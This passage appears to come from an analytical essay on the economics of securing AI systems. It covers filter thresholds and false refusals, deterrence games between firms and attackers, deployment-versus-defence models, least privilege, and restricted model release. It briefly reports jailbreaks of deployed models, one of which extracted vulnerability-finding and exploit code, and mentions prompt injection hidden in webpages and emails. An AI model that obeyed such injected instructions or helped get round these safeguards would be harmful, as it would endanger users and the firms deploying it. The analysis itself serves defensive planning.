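The marginal cost of a filter with an adjustable threshold is likely to rise as the provider lowers the threshold. The filter scores each request by how suspicious it looks, and the provider blocks everything above the threshold. The most suspicious requests are mostly attacks. Each time the threshold is lowered, the newly blocked requests look more ordinary, so a larger share of them are legitimate. In the following invented example, the filter receives 1,000 attacks and a million legitimate requests a day.

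| Threshold | Attacks blocked | False refusals | Extra false refusals per extra attack blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 800 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 900 | 400 | 3 |
| Strict | 950 | 1,400 | 20 |
| Very strict | 990 | 9,400 | 200 |

If a false refusal costs a user $2.50, blocking one more attack costs $50 at the strict setting and $500 at the very strict one. A provider that expects $100 of harm from each attack should choose the strict setting. This argument depends on the filter ranking requests well. If the filter gave many attacks low scores, the cost of blocking one more attack could fall over some range as the setting became stricter.

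Robust training also seems to give diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount of training data, and their fitted curves level off at about 90%. They conclude that using more computing power alone is not a practical way to get far beyond the 74% they achieved.

At any given time, a provider faces a curve showing the lowest cost of reaching each level of security. Lowering a threshold moves the provider along this curve, while an invention such as the probe shifts the whole curve down. Marginal cost can therefore rise along every curve even as the curves move down. Anthropic's final classifier system costs less than the old one and is probably more secure because it uses a different method, not because extra security has a negative cost.

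Reducing the computation a defence needs doesn't necessarily reduce its false refusals. A probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With the probe, checking every answer takes very little computation, but innocent questions about chemistry are no easier to tell apart from dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, false refusals make up a larger share of a defence's remaining burden.

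A fall in refusals doesn't always mean that the curve has shifted. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it had also changed its policy to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of the requests that now get through are ones it used to forbid. It also kept a wider safety margin than it otherwise would have, because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. This fits the marginal rule, since a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage, which justifies more false refusals.

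### Cheaper defences and the best level of risk

When a shift lowers the marginal cost of security, the best level of residual risk falls too. The firm in the worked example faces one attack a year that would cost it $2 million, and has a chance of a breach of

p(z) = 0.5 / (1 + z/k)

where z is its yearly spending. So far k has been $100,000, the amount that halves the chance of a breach. A cheaper method means a smaller k. The firm's best spending satisfies (1 + z/k)² = 1,000,000/k, and the residual risk is $1,000,000 divided by (1 + z/k), so at the optimum

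residual risk = √(1,000,000 × k)

as long as k is below $1 million. Halving the price of protection therefore cuts the best residual risk by about 29%.

| Price of protection | Best yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the original | $0 | 50% | $1,000,000 |
| Twice the original | $247,000 | 22.4% | $447,000 |
| Original | $216,000 | 15.8% | $316,000 |
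| Half the original | $174,000 | 11.2% | $224,000 |
| A tenth of the original | $90,000 | 5% | $100,000 |

As protection gets cheaper, the optimal residual risk falls, but optimal spending first rises and then falls. When protection is very expensive, the firm buys none, so it starts spending only when the price drops. Once protection is cheap, the firm can buy more of it for less money, so a shrinking security budget is not necessarily a sign of neglect.

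Of a defence's costs, only the marginal cost affects how much protection the firm should choose. Suppose the firm also pays a $50,000 licence fee whatever level of protection it chooses. If the vendor halves the fee, the firm saves $25,000 but should keep the same level of protection, because the next unit costs as much as before.

### Changing the system around the model

A firm can also lower its costs by protecting something other than the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025; preprint 2023) argues that most companies should not pay for robust models yet, because attacks are rare and ordinary precautions are cheaper.

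They start with a break-even calculation. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust one has accuracy A − d. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If a normal error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ, the average cost per prediction is

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

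robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp](1 − A + d)

These are equal when

d = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and both kinds of error cost the same. Then d is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. This is a demanding standard, even though the assumptions about attacks favour the robust model. The savings must also cover the cost of training the robust model, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. If the robust model loses half a point of accuracy and each error costs $10, it saves 4.5 cents per prediction. It would then take about 22 million predictions to recover an extra $1 million spent on training.

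The result changes if attacks cost more than normal errors. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the firm could accept losing 8.7 points of accuracy. At 100 times, it could accept losing 48 points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who gets a loan because of an honest mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. Their advice therefore depends on attacks being rare, or on something else stopping them.

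Raff and colleagues suggest that a firm could instead attach a cryptographic signature to each training example to reveal tampering, require a credit card to use the model, or check a random sample of its decisions by hand. They support their argument by reviewing eight cases that researchers or journalists had described as real attacks. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a face check at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key. In another, a printed sticker on a hat defeated face recognition, but the sticker is so conspicuous that a guard would probably notice it.

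They consider a robust model nearly unavoidable in only one of the eight cases. In that case, the antivirus company Cylance had given customers a detector containing a list of text strings that the detector treated as signs of a safe file. Attackers could extract the list and paste the strings into malware, which the detector then passed as safe.

The cases are weaker evidence about what a defence costs than about whether one is needed. Raff and colleagues never estimate the cost of a substitute, and they chose each remedy knowing how the attack had worked. Three of the eight attacks were academic demonstrations, and none of the cases involves an agent built on a language model. The paper also leaves out attacks that people carried out without the help of algorithms, such as the corruption of the chatbot Tay.

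That omission matters because their substitutes work best when a firm can keep hostile input away from the model. A malware detector has to examine hostile files, and an agent that answers customers has to read whatever strangers send. Asking for a credit card would turn away customers, and signatures on the training data would not stop a malicious email. The firm can still limit the damage, for example by capping the number of records the agent can look up, but the agent has to decide what the email means. Such limits may not help against a jailbreak, where the model's answer can itself be harmful.

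Constitutional classifiers lie in between. They leave the chatbot as it is and change the system around it, as Raff and colleagues recommend, but the added part is another machine learning model that has to withstand attack. On a sample of attacks from the bounty programme, the chatbot's safety training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, and adding classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from the classifiers, but only because Anthropic had invested in making them robust.

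Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice for banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build into their products. They also expect the advice to stop applying eventually, because as a company fixes its ordinary weaknesses, fooling the model will become the easiest way to attack it.

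## When attackers respond to the defence

A criminal who starts fooling a company's model because the company has fixed its ordinary weaknesses is responding to its defences. The worked example leaves out such responses, because it uses a fixed breach probability function and assumes one attack every year whatever the firm does. Those assumptions would suit floods, which are no less frequent when a town builds a higher wall, so the town can estimate from past floods what another metre of wall is worth. But attackers choose whether to attack, whom to attack and how hard to try, and a better defence can change all of these choices.

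### The deterrence threshold

Economists analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds. Here the firm is the leader and the attacker is the follower. The firm chooses its defences knowing that attackers will respond with whatever benefits them most.

Suppose a successful attack still costs the firm $2 million but is worth $50,000 to the attacker. The victim's loss and the attacker's gain usually differ. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists some large ransoms, such as the $15 million the casino operator Caesars paid in 2023, and notes that victims also lose money to disruption, legal fees and recovery, whether or not they pay the ransom.

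Let G be the attacker's gain from a success and c the cost of attacking. The attack pays only if p(z)G is greater than c, so the attacker stays away once the chance of success is down to c/G. The level of security that achieves this is the deterrence threshold. On the curve in the worked example, reaching it costs

z = 100,000 × (0.5G/c − 1)

If an attack costs $10,000, the firm must spend $150,000 a year on defence to lower the chance of success to 0.2. It then loses nothing to this attacker. Spending the earlier "optimum" of $216,000 would also keep the attacker away, but it would waste $66,000 a year.

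| Cost of an attack | Chance of success that deters | Spending needed to deter | Firm's best choice | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 50% | $0 | Spend nothing | $0 |
| $10,000 | 20% | $150,000 | Deter | $150,000 |
| $5,000 | 10% | $400,000 | Deter | $400,000 |
| $3,000 | 6% | $733,000 | Spend $216,000 and accept the attack | $532,000 |

When an attack costs the attacker $5,000, a firm that raises its security spending until another dollar saves less than a dollar will miss the best choice. It will stop at $216,000, where its total expected cost, including expected losses from a breach, is $532,000. Just short of $400,000, another dollar reduces the expected loss by only about 40 cents, and the total has risen to $600,000. At $400,000 the attacker gives up, which removes the remaining $200,000 of expected loss and lowers the total to $400,000. The firm can find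 this out only by working out how much deterrence costs and comparing that with $532,000.

A small change in the attacker's costs can also change which policy is best for the firm. On these figures, the change happens when an attack costs about $3,950. If an attack costs slightly more than that, the firm should spend about $532,000 and will have no breaches, but if it costs slightly less, the firm should cut its spending to $216,000 and expect a breach about one year in six.

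The attacker's gain affects deterrence as much as the cost of an attack does. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, De Cornière and Taylor (2024) point out that larger firms are more valuable targets. If the firm's growth doubled the attacker's gain to $100,000 and an attack still cost $10,000, the cost of deterring the attacker would rise from $150,000 to $400,000.

### Cheaper attacks

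Attacks are getting cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. If each victim brings in $2 and the preparation costs $50,000, a program with fewer than 25,000 users isn't worth attacking. If language models cut the preparation cost to $5,000, that threshold falls to 2,500 users.

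Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured these costs in October 2025 for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In a simulation, they ran AI agents against 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476 and found two flaws, at $1,738 each. The average flaw yielded $1,847, a profit of only $109, but the cost of attacks was falling fast. Over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70.2%. By 2026, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, whereas AI discoveries had been reported in ones and tens through most of 2025.

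If the $10,000 attack in the worked example became 70.2% cheaper, deterring it would cost about $739,000 instead of $150,000. The firm should then spend $216,000 and accept the attack. Its expected cost would rise from $150,000 to $532,000 a year, even though its defences worked as well as before. But defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws. If these tools also halved the price of protection, deterrence would cost about $369,000 and accepting the attack about $397,000, so the firm should again choose deterrence.

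### Attackers who can try again

The table allows one attempt a year. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) lets the attacker see the defence and then choose how many independent attempts to pay for, which reverses the answer in the table's last row. If the firm spends $216,000, each attempt has a 15.8% chance of success. At $3,000 an attempt, the attacker does best to pay for six, with a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The firm's total expected cost is then about $1.5 million, so it should spend $733,000 on deterrence instead. Accepting an attack is reasonable only if something, such as monitoring, limits how often the attacker can repeat it.

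A moderate defence can also lead to more attempts, because an attacker who would have got in easily now has to try harder. In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, the attacker's effort roughly doubles as the defender starts to spend, from the equivalent of 1.9 attempts to 3.7. It then falls as the defender spends more, and reaches zero when spending is about three times what it was when the attacker's effort peaked.

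Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best policy is always to deter the attacker, to spend nothing, or to spend something and accept the attack. In one example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The best policy is then either deterrence or spending nothing. By their formulas, a defender whose system falls to just under 80% of attempts should spend about $94,000 on deterrence, but if the system were slightly more vulnerable, the defender should spend nothing.

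### Defences that attackers learn to get round

Attackers can also spend money on better methods. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who invests in AI, which makes attacks stronger in general and also weakens the defences that a firm has installed. The chance of a breach is

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests, h is the strength of the attack (1 at the start), and D is the strength of the defence after the attacker has done what they can to weaken it.

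Suppose q₀ is 50% and the firm installs a defence with D equal to 3, which cuts the chance of a breach to 20%. The attacker then invests, which raises h to 1.5 and halves D, and the chance rises to 37.5%. The investment adds 17.5 percentage points against the defended firm, but would add only 10 against an undefended one, raising the chance from 50% to 60%. If the defence prompted the investment, it lowers the chance of a breach by 12.5 points overall, though a test before the attacker adapted would show a reduction of 30.

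*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) shows that a stronger defence makes known methods unprofitable for some attackers and gives those who remain more to gain from inventing new ones. The paper deals with mobile networks, but its argument about skilled attackers is general. In its model, the value of a method grows with the square of its yield. If known methods yield 8 and a new one would yield 10, inventing it is worth 100 − 64, or 36. If better defences cut the yield of known methods to 3, inventing it is worth 100 − 9, or 91. The firm may see fewer attackers, but a larger share of them will be using methods it has never tested.

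### Finding flaws first or repairing the damage

A firm can also discourage attackers by making a successful attack less valuable. Majumdar and Chavan, whose theorem on patching assumed that testers would keep looking for flaws, also ask how much testing is worth paying for. In their game, the defender and the attacker search for the same flaw. If the defender finds it first, nothing happens. If the attacker finds it first, they have access to the system until the defender fixes the flaw. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both proportional to how long that access lasts.

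Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ the rate at which the defender repairs a compromised system (so the average repair takes 1/μ), and x the attacker's rate of discovery, which rises with effort. The attacker wins the race with probability x/(x + m). After seeing m and μ, the attacker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. At that point

chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

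where θ is the value of access per unit of time, multiplied by how much a unit of effort adds to x and divided by the cost of that unit. If mμ is at least θ, the attacker doesn't search at all. The deterrence threshold therefore depends on the product of the two rates, and doubling either one brings the defender equally close to it. Fast repair deters because an hour of access is worth less than a month of it.

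In one of Majumdar and Chavan's settings, m and μ both start at 1, θ is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time the attacker is inside. Raising m by one costs 1.5, and raising μ by one costs 2. Their formulas give the following results.

| What the defender funds | Chance of compromise | Average time with attacker inside | Expected loss | Loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
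| Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Repair only | 36% | 0.22 | 1.74 | 3.03 |
| Both, with attacks continuing | 33% | 0.20 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Enough of both to deter | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3.43 |

The average times count opportunities without a compromise as zero. At these prices, funding both discovery and repair is the best policy, but it is barely better than funding repair alone. The defender should buy nothing more if a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair at least 6. Deterrence is best if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25. Between these limits, the defender should fund one or both and accept some attacks. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real incidents.

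When the defender funds both discovery and repair and attacks continue, cheaper repair doesn't change the chance of compromise, because the defender buys more repair and less discovery, and the product mμ stays the same. Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can pay for faster repair with one who can't. Attackers get in 58% of the time in both cases, but their average time inside drops from 0.58 to 0.25. A manager who only counted incidents would miss this benefit, even though the damage fell by more than half.

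This applies to harm that builds up over time, such as when an agent keeps following instructions in a poisoned document until somebody notices. Faster repair helps much less when a thief copies a model's weights, because the damage is done once the copy is complete.

Comparing small steps works in this game because the defender's total cost is convex, as Majumdar and Chavan prove. A defender who keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a second-best level of spending. The trap in the worked example therefore doesn't arise in every game with a responsive attacker. Whether it does depends on how the attacker's effort changes as the defence improves.

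### Waiting to see what attackers do

All these calculations require the firm to know what attackers want and what their attacks cost. A firm that doesn't know this can respond to the attacks it sees. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) ask how much a firm loses by working this way. In their model, the defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes into a system, and each dollar spent on a route makes it more expensive for attackers to use. The defender doesn't know any of the routes at first. After each attack, it learns which route the attacker took and moves some of the budget there from routes that attackers haven't used.

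Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit approaches what it would be against the best fixed defence chosen with full knowledge of the system from the start. With 100 equally hard-to-defend routes, the gap is at most about 12% of the security budget after 230 attacks. The firm whose agent receives 500 malicious emails a year would reach that number within six months, while the firm with one serious attack a year would need 230 years.

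Reacting can even be better than planning when the plan is based on a bad guess. Suppose a system has ten targets that look alike, but only one is valuable. A planner who can't tell them apart gives each a tenth of the budget, so the attacker's return on each dollar is ten times what it would be if the planner had known which one was valuable. A defender who reacts to attacks will soon learn which target attackers choose.

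Barth and colleagues state two conditions. The first is that no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender has to survive to learn. The second is that the defender can move the budget without penalty. A firm can reassign staff fairly easily, but it can't get back the money it spent retraining a model.

Böhme and Moore (2010) reach a similar conclusion by modelling a defender who faces 25 threats and knows what each defence costs, but is unsure which attack is cheapest. The attacker knows the cost of each attack, and in each round uses the cheapest one not yet blocked, if it is profitable. When the defender's uncertainty is moderate, a defender who must buy all defences at the start buys 12, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31% return on security spending. A defender who can add more later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 53% return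 by spending less of the money on defences against threats that never appear.

When the uncertainty is greater, a defender who has only one chance to buy defences may buy none, and attacks occur in every round. A defender who can wait buys seven defences at the start and suffers attacks in about 16% of rounds. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches in the news may be side effects of sensible strategies. However, they count only the defender's own costs, and customers might disagree if the firm learned where to spend from a breach of their data.

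### Attackers who are hard to deter

Deterrence works on people who weigh the gains from an attack against its drawbacks, and those gains may not be only financial. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers motivated by curiosity, ideology, trade secrets and national security. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* describes state-backed groups that mix criminal and political aims, so a firm may not know which kind of attacker it faces.

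Such attackers still have costs, but they can gain so much that deterring them isn't worth the expense to the firm. If a success were worth $1 million to a foreign intelligence service and an attack cost $10,000, the firm would have to lower the chance of success to 1% to deter it, which would cost $4.9 million a year. Against this attacker alone, the firm should go back to the original rule and spend $216,000. Bono similarly argues that a good defence may make attackers with a lot at stake change their methods, but won't make them leave the target alone.

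A firm can face both kinds of attacker. Suppose a thief, whose attack costs $5,000, and a spy, whom the firm can't afford to deter, would each attack once a year. If the firm accepts both attacks, its lowest expected total cost is about $794,000. If it spends $400,000 to keep the thief away, the spy has a 10% chance of success and the expected total is $600,000. Deterring the thief is therefore worthwhile even though the spy still attacks.

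For deterrence to work, the attacker also has to know how good the defence is. Suppose a firm spends $150,000, which would deter an attacker with costs of $10,000, but the attacker can't see what the firm has bought and assumes a 30% chance of success, as at similar firms. The attack then looks worth $15,000, so the attacker goes ahead. The firm has a 20% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of $550,000, and it would have done better to spend $216,000. Advertising the defence might help, but a badly defended firm can also claim to be well defended. Ebel and Mitra suggest that either side could gain by spreading false estimates of what an attack would earn or cost.

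Some attackers never check a target's defences. Someone who hides a prompt injection in a webpage may not know which agents will read it, and reaching an extra victim takes almost no extra effort. One firm's defences then have hardly any effect on whether the attack takes place. They protect the firm only by stopping the injection when it arrives.

### Where deterred attackers go

Barth and colleagues imagine that a discouraged attacker might start a legitimate business or attack somebody else. Böhme and Moore give a real example of attackers moving to other targets. When British banks began to require a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell. But criminals kept copying British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks. Fraud on purchases made without the card present also rose much more than the banks had forecast. A bank that counted only the fall in shop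 fraud would have overestimated the benefit of the PIN. A firm that protects its agent against malicious emails should likewise check whether attacks through shared documents increase.

In that case, much of the displaced fraud still hit the banks that had paid for the defence, but displaced attacks often hit somebody else. Böhme and Moore note that criminals who run networks of hijacked computers gather at the most careless internet providers and move to others when those clean up or close.

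Suppose there are two firms like the one in the worked example, and a single attacker with costs of $3,000 attacks one of them each year. The attacker chooses the weaker firm, or picks at random if they are equally secure. Each firm spends $216,000 and has an expected loss of $158,000. If one firm spends slightly more, the attacker always chooses the other. The expected loss of the firm that spends more falls to zero, and the other firm's doubles to $316,000. The extra spending is worth $158,000 to the firm that makes it but almost nothing to the two firms together, and it gives the other firm the same reason to spend a little more.

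## Using the system less, or giving it less access

Both firms in that contest change only how much they spend on defence, not how they use their systems. A firm can also lower its risk by giving a system fewer tasks or less access to data and tools. These choices and the amount of defence worth buying depend on each other.

### Care and activity level

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished the care people take when they do something from their activity level, which is how much of it they do. His main example is driving. Careful drivers watch the road but still sometimes hit pedestrians, so every extra mile adds a little expected harm.

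Under a negligence rule, drivers who have taken due care don't pay for the accidents they cause, so they have no reason to consider pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause. They still take care, but they also stay at home when a trip is worth less to them than its expected harm. With businesses, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi companies pay nothing for accidents, fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

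Pedestrians also choose how much to walk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both drivers and pedestrians to behave optimally, because that would require each of them to bear the whole loss.

When a firm uses a machine learning system, filters and monitoring are forms of care, and the number of tasks the firm gives the system is its activity level. Permissions can be either. Removing a permission that an agent never uses is a form of care, but removing one that it needs also reduces what the agent can do.

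Suppose the firm whose agent receives 500 malicious emails a year gets 50,000 emails in all. Its expected loss of $200,000 is then $4 per email. The agent saves $6 of staff time on each of 20,000 long enquiries and $2 on each of 30,000 short ones. Malicious emails are equally common in both groups. The filter costs $30,000 a year and cuts the expected loss to $1 per email.

| | Agent answers long enquiries only | Agent answers everything |
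|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | $40,000 gain | $20,000 loss |
| With the filter | $70,000 gain | $100,000 gain |

Without the filter, the firm would do best to use the agent only for long enquiries, though switching it off would still be better than letting it answer every email. With the filter, the agent should answer them all. The marginal rule applies to how much the firm uses the agent as well as to its precautions. The firm should give the agent more tasks until the next one is worth no more than the expected loss it adds.

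Not deploying a system reduces the activity level to zero, as when the bank switched off its chatbot. If this firm did the same with its agent, it would lose the $100,000 a year that it gains from using the agent with the filter. That loss can be worth accepting, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre suggests avoiding language models where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### A model in which the firm chooses both

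*The Security Cost of Intelligence*, published by Sukwoong Choi in April 2026, puts both choices into one model. The firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, how much it spends on defence. It takes three other quantities as given. Capability, θ, is how much the AI can do. Readiness, μ, is how well the firm has organised its work to benefit from AI. Loss severity, λ, reflects how far a breach can spread. The firm's profit is

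(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit of deployment, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster than deployment does. The third is the expected loss, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. Wider deployment raises the chance of a breach because each new agent or connection adds to the attack surface, the set of ways someone can attack the system. The last term is spending on defence. With no attackers, the firm would choose α = θ + μ.

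To solve the model, first hold deployment fixed. One more unit of defence costs 1 and avoids λθα²/(α + d)² of expected loss. At the best level these are equal, so α + d = α√(λθ), and

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

The chance of a breach, α/(α + d), is then 1/√(λθ). It doesn't depend on deployment, because a firm that doubles its use of AI also doubles its defences. This result assumes that the attack surface grows in proportion to deployment. Choi shows that if it grows faster, defences can't fully keep up and the chance of a breach rises with deployment.

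The remaining expected loss is α√(λθ). Subtracting that and the cost of defence from the benefits leaves a profit of

[θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

which is highest when

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Profit at that point is half the square of α*. The table gives results for a firm with readiness of 3 and loss severity of 2. Its figures for deployment, defence and profit are index numbers, not dollars or shares of tasks.

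| Capability | Best deployment with no attackers | Best deployment | Defence | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 100% | 3.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 71% | 2.36 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.34 | 4.28 | 35% | 2.75 |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, each unit of deployment brings in 1.5 more, but its security burden (defence plus remaining loss) rises by 2, so the firm should use the better system less. As capability rises from 2 to 4, each unit brings in 2 more and the burden rises by only about 1.66, so the firm should use the system more again. When λ is above 1, deployment is lowest where capability equals loss severity.

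Choi calls this fall the deployment paradox. Profit falls too, so a firm with the weakest system in the table would earn less if it switched to any of the others. An upgrade would raise profit only if the new system's capability were above 4.5, nine times that of the old one.

### No defence, or no deployment

In the table's first row, the firm buys no defence. The first unit of defence avoids λθ of expected loss and costs 1, so it isn't worth buying when λθ is 1 or less. The 100% in that row means that the firm has no dedicated defence for the extra exposure its AI creates, not that a breach is certain. The firm's ordinary security continues as before.

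Even then, the firm responds to the risk by deploying less, which is the only security measure it takes for AI. Its best deployment in this case is μ + θ(1 − λ). At a capability of 0.25, for example, it deploys 2.75, compared with 3.25 if there were no attackers.

If loss severity were 5 instead of 2, the firm shouldn't deploy at all for any capability between about 1.5 and 10.5, because the formula for best deployment would be negative. Choi writes that a firm shuts its AI down altogether once severity passes μ + 1, but that holds only in this range. With a capability of 0.5, the same firm should still deploy about 1.34.

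Counting outsiders' losses also lowers the best level of deployment. Suppose outsiders lose half as much from a breach as the firm does, and capability is 2. A planner who controlled both deployment and defence would cut deployment from the firm's choice of 2.00 to 1.10, and would buy 1.45 units of defence for each unit of deployment instead of 1. A regulator who could limit deployment but not control defence would cut deployment to 1.00. If outsiders lost as much as the firm, the planner would allow 0.34 units of deployment and the regulator would allow none.

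A regulator's cap on deployment limits a firm's activity but doesn't make the firm more careful. Choi therefore treats caps as a fallback and prefers rules that limit how far a breach can spread. Negligence rules have the opposite weakness, since they make drivers careful, for example, but don't limit how much they drive.

### Do more capable systems get more authority?

Deployment falls in this model only because capability appears in the damage term, λαθ. Damage depends on a system's authority, meaning its access to data and tools and its freedom to act, and the basic model sets authority equal to capability. Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority before they have controls to match, not that capability itself causes damage.

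The evidence that excessive authority grows with capability is indirect. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22% applied access controls consistently. IBM found that 97% of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls, but that figure includes no comparison with organisations that had no incident. Both surveys suggest that excessive authority is common, but they don't measure whether it grows with capability, and Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset does.

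The effect disappears if authority stays fixed. If the firm in the table buys better systems but gives each one only the authority of the first, its best level of deployment rises from 2.5 to 3, 4 and 6. If authority grew with the square root of capability, deployment would stop falling at a capability of 0.63 instead of 2. In the basic model, the effect also disappears if loss severity is 1 or less. But if authority grew with the square of capability, deployment could fall at any severity above 0.25.

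This exposes a weakness in the argument, because a firm that buys a better system can give it the old one's jobs and permissions, and should then be no worse off. An upgrade can reduce profit only if the new system needs wide access to be useful, or if the firm doesn't control what access it gets. The surveys make the second explanation plausible. If it is correct, poor access control causes the paradox. But the steady rise to 6 is too optimistic, because it depends on an agent with narrow permissions keeping all the benefits of its greater capability.

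The model also doesn't show which real firms are affected. Choi gives healthcare a severity of 2 because its average breach cost IBM's respondents $9.77 million, twice the average of $4.88 million for all industries. In the basic model, the paradox can occur only when severity is above 1. But the average industry is set at 1 only by convention, so a score of 2 doesn't show that healthcare firms are affected. A better test would be to follow firms with large potential losses and weak access controls. If they keep expanding their use of AI as it improves, the paradox doesn't describe them.

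### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access each task requires. In the model, it lowers loss severity. When capability is 2, halving severity from 2 to 1 raises the firm's best deployment from 2.00 to 3.17 and its profit from 2.00 to 5.03. Doubling capability instead would raise profit only to 2.75. A firm with poor controls may therefore gain more by tightening its permissions than by buying a more capable system.

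Limiting the email agent to 20 records per email would lower the firm's expected loss from $4 to 40 cents per email. The agent could then answer every email, and the firm would gain $160,000 a year, provided the limit cost nothing. The $30,000 filter would no longer be worth buying, since it would save only another $15,000.

Setting such limits may require a company to redesign how its systems share data, and each further restriction tends to be harder than the last. Choi shows that a firm can therefore be right to leave its agents with more authority than they need for a while. A law that made firms spend more on security might not help, since they could spend the money on detecting attacks and leave their agents' permissions as wide as before.

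### Restricted release

Developers can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, about 150 organisations according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Less than three months later, it released a public version, Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

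Anthropic now offers the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. As with Fable 5, flagged questions usually go to an older model, now Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

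Vetting users lowers the chance that a user is an attacker, while safeguards lower the chance that an attacker succeeds. Suppose one public user in 1,000 is an attacker, and the safeguards let one attacker in 100 succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then one in 100,000 per use. A version with no safeguards would carry the same risk per use if only one vetted user in 100,000 were an attacker. But a thief who stole a vetted user's password would get the unguarded version, so the developer also has to trust its customers' security.

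Vetting shuts out honest people who don't qualify or haven't applied, while safeguards give everyone a weaker tool for some subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the guarded model scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference there. For the cybersecurity tests, where the safeguards should matter most, the company lists only Mythos 5.2's score.

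When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request). It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Days after the launch, the US government showed much less tolerance by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

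For most users, the suspension reduced the risk from using these models to zero but left them without the models for 19 days. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much harm the jailbreak would have done during that time. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed no abilities unique to the new models. If so, attackers could have got similar help elsewhere and the suspension prevented little harm, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

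### Keeping a model inside the company

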